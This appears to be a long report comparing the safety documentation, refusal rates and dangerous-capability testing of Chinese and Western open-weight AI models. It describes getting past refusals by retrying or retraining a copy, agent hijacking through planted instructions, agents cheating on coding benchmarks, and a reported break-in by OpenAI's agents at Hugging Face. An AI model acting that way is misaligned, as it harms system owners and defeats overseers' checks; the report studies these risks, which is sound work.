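# Safety documentation and risk commitments of Chinese and Western open-weight AI developers

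## Open-weight models and the question of their safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The best-known are the large language models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models: Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen family, and Moonshot AI with its Kimi family. In the West, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French firm Mistral also publish weights, though OpenAI and Google sell access to their most capable models without releasing the weights.

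In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted 22 models from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open-weight model on a leaderboard where users vote between answers. They put the Chinese share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, at 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, slightly more than the American share. In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, put the share at 41 per cent for the year to July 2026, also using Hugging Face data. If the two counts are comparable, the share more than doubled in about a year.

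The companies differ in how much they say about safety when they publish a model. Saying little may suggest that a company has done little safety work, but whether that inference is sound depends on what a company hands over when it publishes weights.

### What a download contains

Weights are the numbers that a language model acquires in training. The model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights as multipliers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights encode what the model has learned about grammar, facts and programming.

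Open-weight models can have a great many parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), a Vietnamese business report, the download takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model requires a server with about eight of Nvidia's specialised graphics cards. Anyone may download the model, but few people can run it at home. Other models need less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. It can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

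Many people call open-weight models "open source", which is somewhat misleading. Programmers can read an open-source program's code, find a faulty line, correct it and rebuild the program. But nobody can tell from reading 2.8 trillion weights what a model will do when a user asks it for help with a poison, and the company mostly keeps the training data and code needed to rebuild the model. Meinhardt and colleagues describe release as a gradient from fully closed models to models that anyone can download under various licences. Many people argue that "true" open source requires data and code as well, but few developers release them. In AI the term primarily means open weights, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains.

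Outsiders cannot read from a model's weights which dangerous material the company removed from the training data or how it taught the model to decline requests. They have to rely on what the company writes or test the model.

With a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Users send text through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive only the model's output. Suppose that a month after release, researchers find a phrase that gets a model to write ransomware. The operator of a hosted service can block the phrase that afternoon, retrain the model over the following weeks and replace it for every user at once, or switch it off if necessary. A developer that has published the weights can do all of this on its own servers and post a corrected version for download, but it has no access to the copies on other people's computers, so anyone who wants to exploit the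 flaw can keep using the old version.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, wrote in its July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw a model once its weights are out. The post also counts permanence among the benefits for users, because no provider can change or discontinue the model they build on. For example, 2,000 engineers at the finance company Revolut program with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the company's own servers, according to *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka.

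### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A model-level safeguard is a protection that the developer trains into the weights. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's bank account, the model refuses because the developer trained it on many similar requests, with refusals as the right answer.

A system-level safeguard is a protection that a model's host runs around the model. For example, suppose someone uses a hosted chatbot to write hundreds of messages that pose as a bank, and a filter flags them and the company closes the account. The model may have written every message without refusing, but the company could stop the user because it could see the account and the full series of requests.

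A downloaded model includes its model-level safeguards but none of the system-level ones. A careful business will add its own filters and account checks, but a fraudster has no reason to. Someone who has the weights can also often remove the trained refusals with further training. UK AISI's testers got past refusals without retraining the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of their hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but it complied after they tried the task a few more times.

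Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology cited by Semafor, argues that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. This seems right for the worry that American firms' data will end up in China, because a file of weights cannot send data anywhere on its own. For misuse, the developer also matters, because a new host can supply filters but the refusals in the weights, or the lack of them, come from whoever trained the model.

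### The developers and their current models

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model surprised investors and Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any American company had before. Z.ai and Moonshot AI are start-ups too, and Meinhardt and colleagues observe that all three have limited computing power and each concentrate on one flagship model, whereas Alibaba has a large cloud business and maintains models of many sizes. Tencent, Baidu and other Chinese companies also publish weights.

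By late 2026 several developers were offering models as hosted services before publishing the weights, a practice known as staged release. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the weights followed after three weeks of further training. Z.ai has gone furthest. It launched GLM-5.4 in November without weights and promised to publish them after "safety hardening", but gave no date. Xataka treats safety as the official reason for a decision that was also commercial, since Z.ai had already begun to raise its prices. Both motives may be real, because Z.ai also held back the API until the end of a safety evaluation, which costs it sales.

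Meta itself announced the release of its model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The release dates below for the older American models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. DeepSeek's entry is based on a comparison that Mistral published with Large 4. The list of new releases from OpenAI between 22 September and 4 November 2026 includes no open-weight model.

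| Developer | Country | Newest open-weight model, November 2026 | Release of the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | About two weeks after launch; the successor, GLM-5.4, is a hosted service only | Xataka |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | By late October 2026 | Mistral |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | Preview in July 2026, with weights promised "soon" | Xinhua |
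| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | CafeF |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Meta |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | Stanciuc |

In 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues observed Chinese developers shifting to permissive licences that allow almost any use. A year later, Z.ai dropped the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.3 and began to require a safety review of providers with more than 10 billion dollars in revenue. Moonshot AI asks very large operators of K3.1 Pro to reach a separate agreement. Such terms can bind a large cloud company but do little to restrict an anonymous user who has downloaded the weights.

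### Disclosure, commitments, safeguards and behaviour

A company that says it takes safety seriously may mean any of four things, and it can do well on one and badly on another.

Disclosure is what a developer writes about a model and its tests. It usually takes the form of a model card, a short document describing the model, its tests and its limits. Western laboratories often add a system card, a longer report on safety tests and the safeguards in place at release. Commitments are what a developer promises to do, for example in a frontier safety framework, a company policy that names thresholds of dangerous capability and the company's response when a model reaches them. Safeguards are the protections the developer builds. For a downloadable model, these are the model-level protections. Behaviour is what the released model does when tested, for example how often it declines harmful requests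 (its refusal rate) or how much it helps an attacker who tries to get round its refusals.

Announcements of open-weight models tend to mix safeguards, commitments and claims about behaviour. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open went through extra safety training and met release criteria derived from the company's own framework. The training is a safeguard and the criteria are part of a commitment, but neither shows how often the model refuses. OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss. It published a model card and a research paper, trained the model for safety, and tested a deliberately corrupted copy under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It also made a claim about behaviour, reporting that the gpt-oss models do about as well as its closed models on OpenAI's own safety benchmarks.

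Some Chinese developers also disclose safety tests. According to CafeF, Tencent reported tests of its Hy4 model's hacking and biology skills when it presented the model in November 2026, before it had published the weights.

Mistral tested its own model and four rivals on the cyber-related requests from three public collections of harmful prompts. Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of them, Kimi K3 94 per cent, GLM-5.3 87 per cent, Google's Gemma 4 31B 84 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 51 per cent. This is limited evidence, because Mistral has an interest in coming first and requests about hacking are only one kind of harmful request. The results do not follow a simple division between Chinese and Western developers, since two of the three Chinese models refused more often than Google's, while the third refused far less often than any other model in the test.

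### How far open models trail closed ones

These safety questions matter more because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap since January had averaged four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from several dozen benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Eight points is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of around three months.

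Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly behind the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older. But Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap. A lag estimated from a single pair of models is therefore rather uncertain, and the average is more reliable.

UK AISI measured only hacking skill. For each open model, it found the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The institute also runs simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude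 Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the 32-step network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in hacking even at its release, so V4-Pro's lag there must be more than seven months. The simulated networks also have no defenders, and the institute considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. It warns against extending the result to other abilities, or to the jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, dated 16 October 2026, of 6 to 7 months for hacking alone, with GLM-5.3 as the leading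 open model. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure does not establish that the gap has widened.

UK AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. These abilities are already of some practical use. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article,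 thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

On either view, it matters how these models behave after release, and most people choosing one can judge it by little except what the developer has written. A long safety report may be a good sign if the companies that write one also have the staff to train a model carefully. But the report may equally describe protections that the next user trains away, and a developer that publishes almost nothing may have trained its model to refuse just as often. Do differences in developers' disclosure and commitments tell us anything about how their released models behave?

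## Model cards and technical reports: what each developer discloses

A model card is usually the text on the model's Hugging Face page, and the developer decides what goes into it. Some developers also publish a technical report, which can be dozens of pages long and mostly explains how they built the model. The report may cover something the card omits, so it helps to review the two documents separately. It also helps to check every card against the same list of questions, because a long card can look thorough and still contain nothing about safety.

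### A checklist of seven items

A careful user would want to know the following before running a model:

- Training data: where the text came from and what the developer filtered out.
- Refusal results: how often the model declines harmful requests.
- Resistance to manipulated prompts: whether the refusals hold when someone disguises a harmful request, for example as a scene in a film script. People call such tricks jailbreaks.
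- Dangerous-capability results: whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by writing attack software or working with a virus.
- Agent security: how often hostile text in an email or document takes control of an AI agent that reads it (agent hijacking).
- Known limitations: where the model fails, or where the developer has not tested it.
- Outside testing: whether anyone outside the company tested the model for safety or reviewed the company's tests, and what they found.

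An item counts as disclosed if the developer gives a concrete result or description and enough about the method for readers to know what was measured. It counts as partly disclosed if the developer reports doing the work but gives no result, or if the result covers only part of the item. Otherwise it counts as absent. For example, if a company writes that it trained its model to refuse harmful requests, its refusal results are partly disclosed. If it adds that the model refused 90 per cent of 500 requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, the results are disclosed.

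The ratings measure how much a developer discloses, whether or not the results are good. A developer that reports a refusal rate of 50 per cent has disclosed as much as one that reports 99 per cent. Each rating applies to the card on a particular date, because developers can edit cards at any time.

### OpenAI's card for gpt-oss

OpenAI published the model card for gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, the day it released the weights. OpenAI writes that it trained the models on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It also removed hazardous biological material using filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It doesn't name the sources of the text, so the training data is only partly disclosed.

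OpenAI reports its open-weight model's refusal results by category of harmful request, alongside those of o4-mini, one of its closed models. It also added known jailbreaks to requests that the open-weight model should refuse, and reports how often the model still behaved safely.

OpenAI discloses its tests for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and the ability to do AI research. For the first two, it also gives results for the copy of gpt-oss-120b that it had trained to be harmful. Neither version reached the level that OpenAI's framework calls "High".

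Agent security is harder to classify but counts as partly disclosed. OpenAI tested whether the gpt-oss models keep to a developer's instructions when a user's message contradicts them, and reports that they generally did worse than o4-mini. This is related to agent hijacking, but in a hijacking the user is honest and the hostile text is in something the agent reads while working.

OpenAI is fairly frank about limitations. It reports that the gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini on two tests of factual questions. It also warns developers not to show users the models' chain of thought, the working notes they write before an answer, because it didn't train those notes to follow its safety policies. Independent experts reviewed the experiments on the harmful copy, and OpenAI reports that it acted on about half of their recommendations. OpenAI discloses both limitations and outside testing, which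 brings its total to five of the seven items, with the other two partly disclosed.

### What Z.ai did not report about GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the American government. Each chapter of its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares CAISI's results with any the developer had published. On coding, Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard benchmarks and placed its ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two closed models from Anthropic. The chapters on cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards each note that Z.ai had not reported any benchmark results in those areas.

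These three remarks account for four checklist items because the chapter on safeguards covers both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. There are no results on refusals, jailbreak resistance, agent security or, at least for hacking, dangerous capabilities.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the tests itself, with mixed results. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it seemed to resist new ones for longer than the other open-weight models in the test. It also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. However, it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, and it never refused when the testers had it develop working attacks on a web browser's code. Z.ai's silence might suggest that it had bad results to hide, but some of these results would have reflected well on it. The simplest explanation may be that it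 hadn't run such tests, or didn't think its customers would care about them.

Z.ai's published results show that a developer can report its scores correctly and still overstate what its model can do. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on two public benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science and competition mathematics. But on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than Opus 4.6, an older model than the two Z.ai had compared it with. Because that benchmark is private, its questions can't have leaked into training data, as those of public benchmarks may.

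### GLM-5.3: do hacking scores count as safety disclosure?

As of 6 September 2026, Z.ai's next card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model's scores on three hacking benchmarks and describes the test settings in detail, but has no safety section.

CyberGym tests whether a model can find a known type of flaw in real software and trigger it. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 84.5 per cent of 1,507 tasks, up from 77.2 per cent for GLM-5.2. ExploitGym requires a working attack. Given six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 39. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2.

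The footnotes in *GLM-5.3* explain how Z.ai produced these scores. On ExploitBench, Z.ai ran each task three times and counted every capability the model reached in any run. If the model crashed the browser in one run and read the browser's memory in another, it got credit for both. This raises the score, but it is a sensible way to estimate danger because an attacker can also try three times. On ExploitGym, Z.ai based the time limit on how fast each model produces text, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much in two hours, and it solved almost three times as many tasks, 105 against 36. With six hours, Kimi K3 solved 70, narrowing the gap. Some of GLM-5.3's lead is probably due to speed rather than skill, though that distinction may not matter to an attacker with limited time.

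There is a good argument for counting these scores as safety disclosure, even though Z.ai published them to advertise the model. If a hospital's security team reads that a free model now builds three times as many working attacks as its predecessor did two months earlier, it learns that it needs to install security updates faster.

But the advertising does affect which scores appear. Z.ai lists the hacking results among the model's selling points, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", and a developer advertising a skill will publish high scores and may leave out low ones. Z.ai also doesn't draw any conclusion from the results, name a level of hacking skill it would consider too dangerous to release, or report how often the model refuses to help an attacker.

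It is also hard to decide which benchmark scores count as safety disclosure. PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published AI research. OpenAI used it in the gpt-oss card as a test of dangerous capability, because a model that does AI research well might speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. Alibaba reports a PaperBench score of 93 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, above the closed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but presents it only as an achievement. If every such score counted as safety disclosure, any card with enough benchmarks would qualify as a safety document.

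A workable rule is to count a capability score as a dangerous-capability result when the task is itself an attack. Writing a working exploit for Chrome is an attack regardless of intent. Reproducing a research paper would need a further argument to count as dangerous, and Alibaba doesn't make one. Under this rule, GLM-5.3's dangerous-capability results are partly disclosed, because Z.ai covers hacking but not biology or chemistry. The scores don't help with any of the other six items, including whether the model refuses to help a criminal.

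Some evidence from outside the card suggests that the scores are about right. Before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, American and British government testers ran it on ExploitBench. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which match the 32.2 and 24.4 in Z.ai's table. However, Z.ai describes running only GLM-5.3 on this benchmark, so it may have copied the other two scores from the official testers.

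The missing information on training data also affects how readers interpret the hacking scores. *GLM-5.3* reports only that the model shares its base with GLM-5.2, that all the gains came from later training, and that hacking skill grew faster than Z.ai expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai was surprised that the model also became much better at exploiting them. The word "emergent" is therefore only partly accurate, and someone who read only the card would not know that part of this skill was a training goal.

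The same article reports that Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. This could have counted as outside testing, but the 6 September card doesn't mention the partners or their findings, so outside testing counts as absent.

### Alibaba and Moonshot AI

By 12 August 2026 Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.8, which it had previewed in July. The Qwen team's model card, as of that date, reports results on 31 benchmarks, with 20 numbered notes on how the team ran them. None of the benchmarks tests hacking, biology or refusals, and the card does not describe the training data. It mentions only technical limitations, for example that the model accepts only text and that a setting to prevent repetition may make it mix languages. The card therefore partly discloses known limitations and omits the other six items.

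Some of the gaps are odd, given what Alibaba recommends the model for. The Qwen team promotes it for professional work and reports that it scores 60.2 on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A clinic might reasonably take this as encouragement to use the model, but the documentation doesn't warn that it can get medical questions wrong or describe the kinds of mistakes it makes.

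Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few months before K3.1 Pro. The copy of the *Kimi K3* report that Dell hosted on 26 August has no safety section either, but a footnote gives refusal counts for other companies' models on Kimi Code Bench, Moonshot AI's own set of 80 programming tasks, some of which involve security. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten times and GPT-5.5 three times. Claude Fable 5 refused once and triggered a "fallback" 13 times, which means that a different model took over.

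Moonshot AI doesn't give a refusal figure for Kimi K3. The footnote reports a rival's refusals because they lower its score, which a fair comparison should point out. If Kimi K3 attempted every task, that would partly explain why it scored 72.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8. It would also matter to anyone worried about misuse.

Moonshot AI may not have considered publishing a refusal figure, since one might have made it look good. In Mistral's later tests, Kimi K3 refused nearly all the harmful requests about hacking. However, TechInformed reports that government testers found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during their evaluation. The two findings are compatible because Mistral's prompts were obviously harmful, while an exploit-writing task can look like ordinary security work.

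The technical report for Kimi K3 may fill gaps in its model card, including the missing dangerous-capability item. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the weights by 27 July and further details on training and evaluation with the report. The report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), appeared on that date. The abstract of the 47-page document covers the model's architecture, training and performance but does not mention safety. Diogenes's independent study notes, *Kimi K3*, include a file on the model's evaluation that covers a "cyber-capability evaluation". It isn't clear whether that means Moonshot AI's own test or the one by the government testers.

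These cards do mention one kind of safety-relevant behaviour, though not prominently. An agent may cheat to get a high score, for example by downloading the finished program it is supposed to write. Z.ai writes that it used automatic checks to stop such "malicious behaviors" on one coding benchmark, and the Qwen team blocked the relevant commands on the same benchmark. Neither developer reports how many times its model tried to cheat. A company planning to run an agent on its own servers would want that number, because an agent that ignores the rules of a test may ignore other rules too.

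### Meta's Muse Glimmer

In August 2026, two months before Muse Spark Open, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single good graphics card. The model card for a compressed version, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (copy from 13 August), has a long section on trust and safety.

Meta partially discloses its training data, in one sentence. Meta used public data, data from third parties and information from its own products and services, and outside vendors and its own staff curated the data.

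On refusals, Meta says it trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, penalised policy violations during further training, and built test sets of adversarial prompts. But it gives no refusal rate or jailbreak success rate. It is also unclear what Meta tested, because the card refers to systems made up of Muse Glimmer and "those safeguards" without mentioning any safeguards earlier. If the tests included filters on prompts and answers, the results would apply to a protected service rather than the bare model people download. Both items are partly disclosed.

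Meta's disclosure is strongest on agent security. It reports results on Siren AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent works with. The attacks succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Glimmer, 25.6 per cent against Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3 per cent against Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller Alibaba model. A second benchmark, CI Memories, measures how often a model reveals personal information where it shouldn't. Muse Glimmer did so in 26.4 per cent of cases, Gemma in 12.1 and Qwen in 53.4. Meta published these figures even though Google's model did better on both benchmarks, which is a reason to take them seriously. Gemma may have revealed less partly because it shares less in general, since it also shared less of the information it should have shared.

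To assess dangerous capabilities, Meta tested Muse Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry on six benchmarks. The model led its size class on two of them, one by a small margin, and trailed Kimi K3 on all six. Meta therefore concludes that it is unlikely to enable new threats, because stronger open models already exist. This argument is reasonable, but Kimi K3 needs a server full of specialised chips, while Muse Glimmer runs on a home computer. A weaker model that more people can use may still add some risk. Meta also tested whether the model could help a real attacker overcome practical obstacles, but reports only its conclusion that the risk is "moderate or lower".

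Meta reports no new hacking test of Muse Glimmer. It infers a moderate or lower risk because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same rating. Such an inference takes less work than a test and is usually safe, but it can fail when hacking skill grows much faster than the developer expects, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Meta therefore discloses only part of its dangerous-capability results, with the opposite gap to Z.ai's.

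Meta's model card lists several limitations, including untested languages and a warning that the model is not meant for users under 18. It does not name any outside tester.

### The cards side by side

The first row of the table gives the date of each copy, or of publication for gpt-oss. The ratings cover the cards alone.

| Item | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
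|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 September 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 5 August 2025 |
| Training data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Refusal results | Absent | Absent | Absent (rivals' only) | Partly | Disclosed |
| Manipulated prompts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Disclosed |
| Dangerous capabilities | Partly (hacking) | Absent | Absent | Partly (biology and chemistry) | Disclosed |
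| Agent security | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosed | Partly |
| Known limitations | Absent | Partly (technical only) | Absent | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Outside testing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosed |

Of the 21 ratings for the three Chinese cards, 19 are "absent", compared with one for the two American cards. Five cards are a small sample, but the difference is large, and it can't be because the Chinese models are less capable. Meta wrote far more about the safety of Muse Glimmer, which has only 30 billion parameters, than Alibaba wrote about the safety of a model with 80 times as many parameters.

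The gap is specific to safety. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scores how open developers are about weights, training data, methods and other matters, and it gave Muse Glimmer, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash the same score of 44 points. Chinese developers often explain in detail how they built a model, and Moonshot AI published much of the software behind Kimi K3, according to Diogenes. They seem to regard a release mainly as a contribution to engineering, and write for readers who want to run the model or build on it.

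As a result, outsiders sometimes learn about a Chinese model from its competitors. Alibaba reports no hacking score for Qwen3.8-Max, its hosted version of the model, but a table in Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* gives it 78.5 per cent on CyberGym. The hijacking rate for Qwen3.6-27B comes from Meta. These figures are useful, but a competitor chooses the benchmark and settings and has no reason to get the best performance from someone else's model.

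### Exceptions on both sides

The most important exception on the Chinese side is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 with a paper almost entirely about training methods. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version whose supplementary material includes a long safety evaluation. DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in many languages, and against jailbreaks. It concluded that the model alone, which is what people download, had a moderate level of safety, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and that adding DeepSeek's filtering system made it much safer.

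On the checklist, the *Nature* paper discloses refusal results and resistance to manipulated prompts. DeepSeek wrote a proper safety evaluation when it submitted the paper to a journal whose reviewers asked about safety, which suggests that the cards contain so little because nobody reviews them before they go up on Hugging Face. But the evaluation appeared eight months after the weights, when people had already downloaded, modified and built on the model.

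Tencent's tests of Hy4 show that DeepSeek isn't the only exception. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai refers readers to its technical report on GLM-5. Even if that report has a good section on safety, it covers an earlier model that lacked GLM-5.3's hacking skills.

Western developers have also published models with hardly any documentation. In its 2023 card for the chat version of its first model, Mistral wrote that the model had no moderation mechanisms. That December, it posted only a download link to the weights of its next model, Mixtral, and published a description three days later. Meta also disclosed less about its earlier models than about Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis gives Muse Glimmer a higher openness score than Llama 4 Maverick, partly because Meta explained more about its methods.

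Mistral has changed its approach since then. The refusal rates it published with Mistral Large 4 count as partial disclosure under the checklist because they cover only hacking. That is more than Z.ai, Alibaba or Moonshot AI disclosed in their cards, but less than OpenAI disclosed a year earlier.

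## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

The test results in a model card usually describe the model as the developer released it. This is appropriate for a hosted service, because customers cannot change the model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it, so before publishing the weights a developer needs to estimate what the model could do after someone has deliberately altered it.

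*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release. One test asks for long written answers about creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 per cent on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The team then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the experts. The zero shows that the refusals work, but the copy's score is a better guide to what a determined person could get out of the downloaded model.

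### Who might alter a model

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) with Z.ai. It groups the people who might misuse an open-weight model by their resources. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it thoroughly and build software around it. A few well-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

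An open-weight developer that worries mainly about misuse by amateurs still has to test what professionals could do with the model, because if a professional team strips out its refusals and uploads the result, an amateur can download it the same day. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by the most capability a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and set lower danger thresholds than they would for a hosted model.

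Wallace and colleagues also recommend comparing the new model with what people can already get elsewhere. If a free model with the same abilities has been available for months, releasing another one adds little risk. This comparison is sensible, but they point out that each release can look harmless next to the previous one while the series as a whole takes open models past a dangerous level. Developers should therefore also check the new model's absolute level of capability.

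### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights, OpenAI tried to determine whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry, or in hacking (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

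The OpenAI team played the role of an attacker who has technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained a copy to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it lost none of its general ability. They then gave copies extra training in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking. They did not test the framework's remaining category, self-improvement, because they considered the model far from the threshold and doubted that a little more training would close the gap.

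OpenAI compared the gpt-oss results with those of its closed model o3, which it had rated below "High", and of three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Its argument that gpt-oss would add little risk therefore depended partly on what Chinese companies had already released.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the team's other three tests. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training in this skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological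 abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on hacking tests. The team used competition puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program, and five simulated networks. No model, including o3, got through any of the networks without hints. Extra training improved the puzzle results only slightly, partly because gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests, so training it not to refuse gained nothing. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

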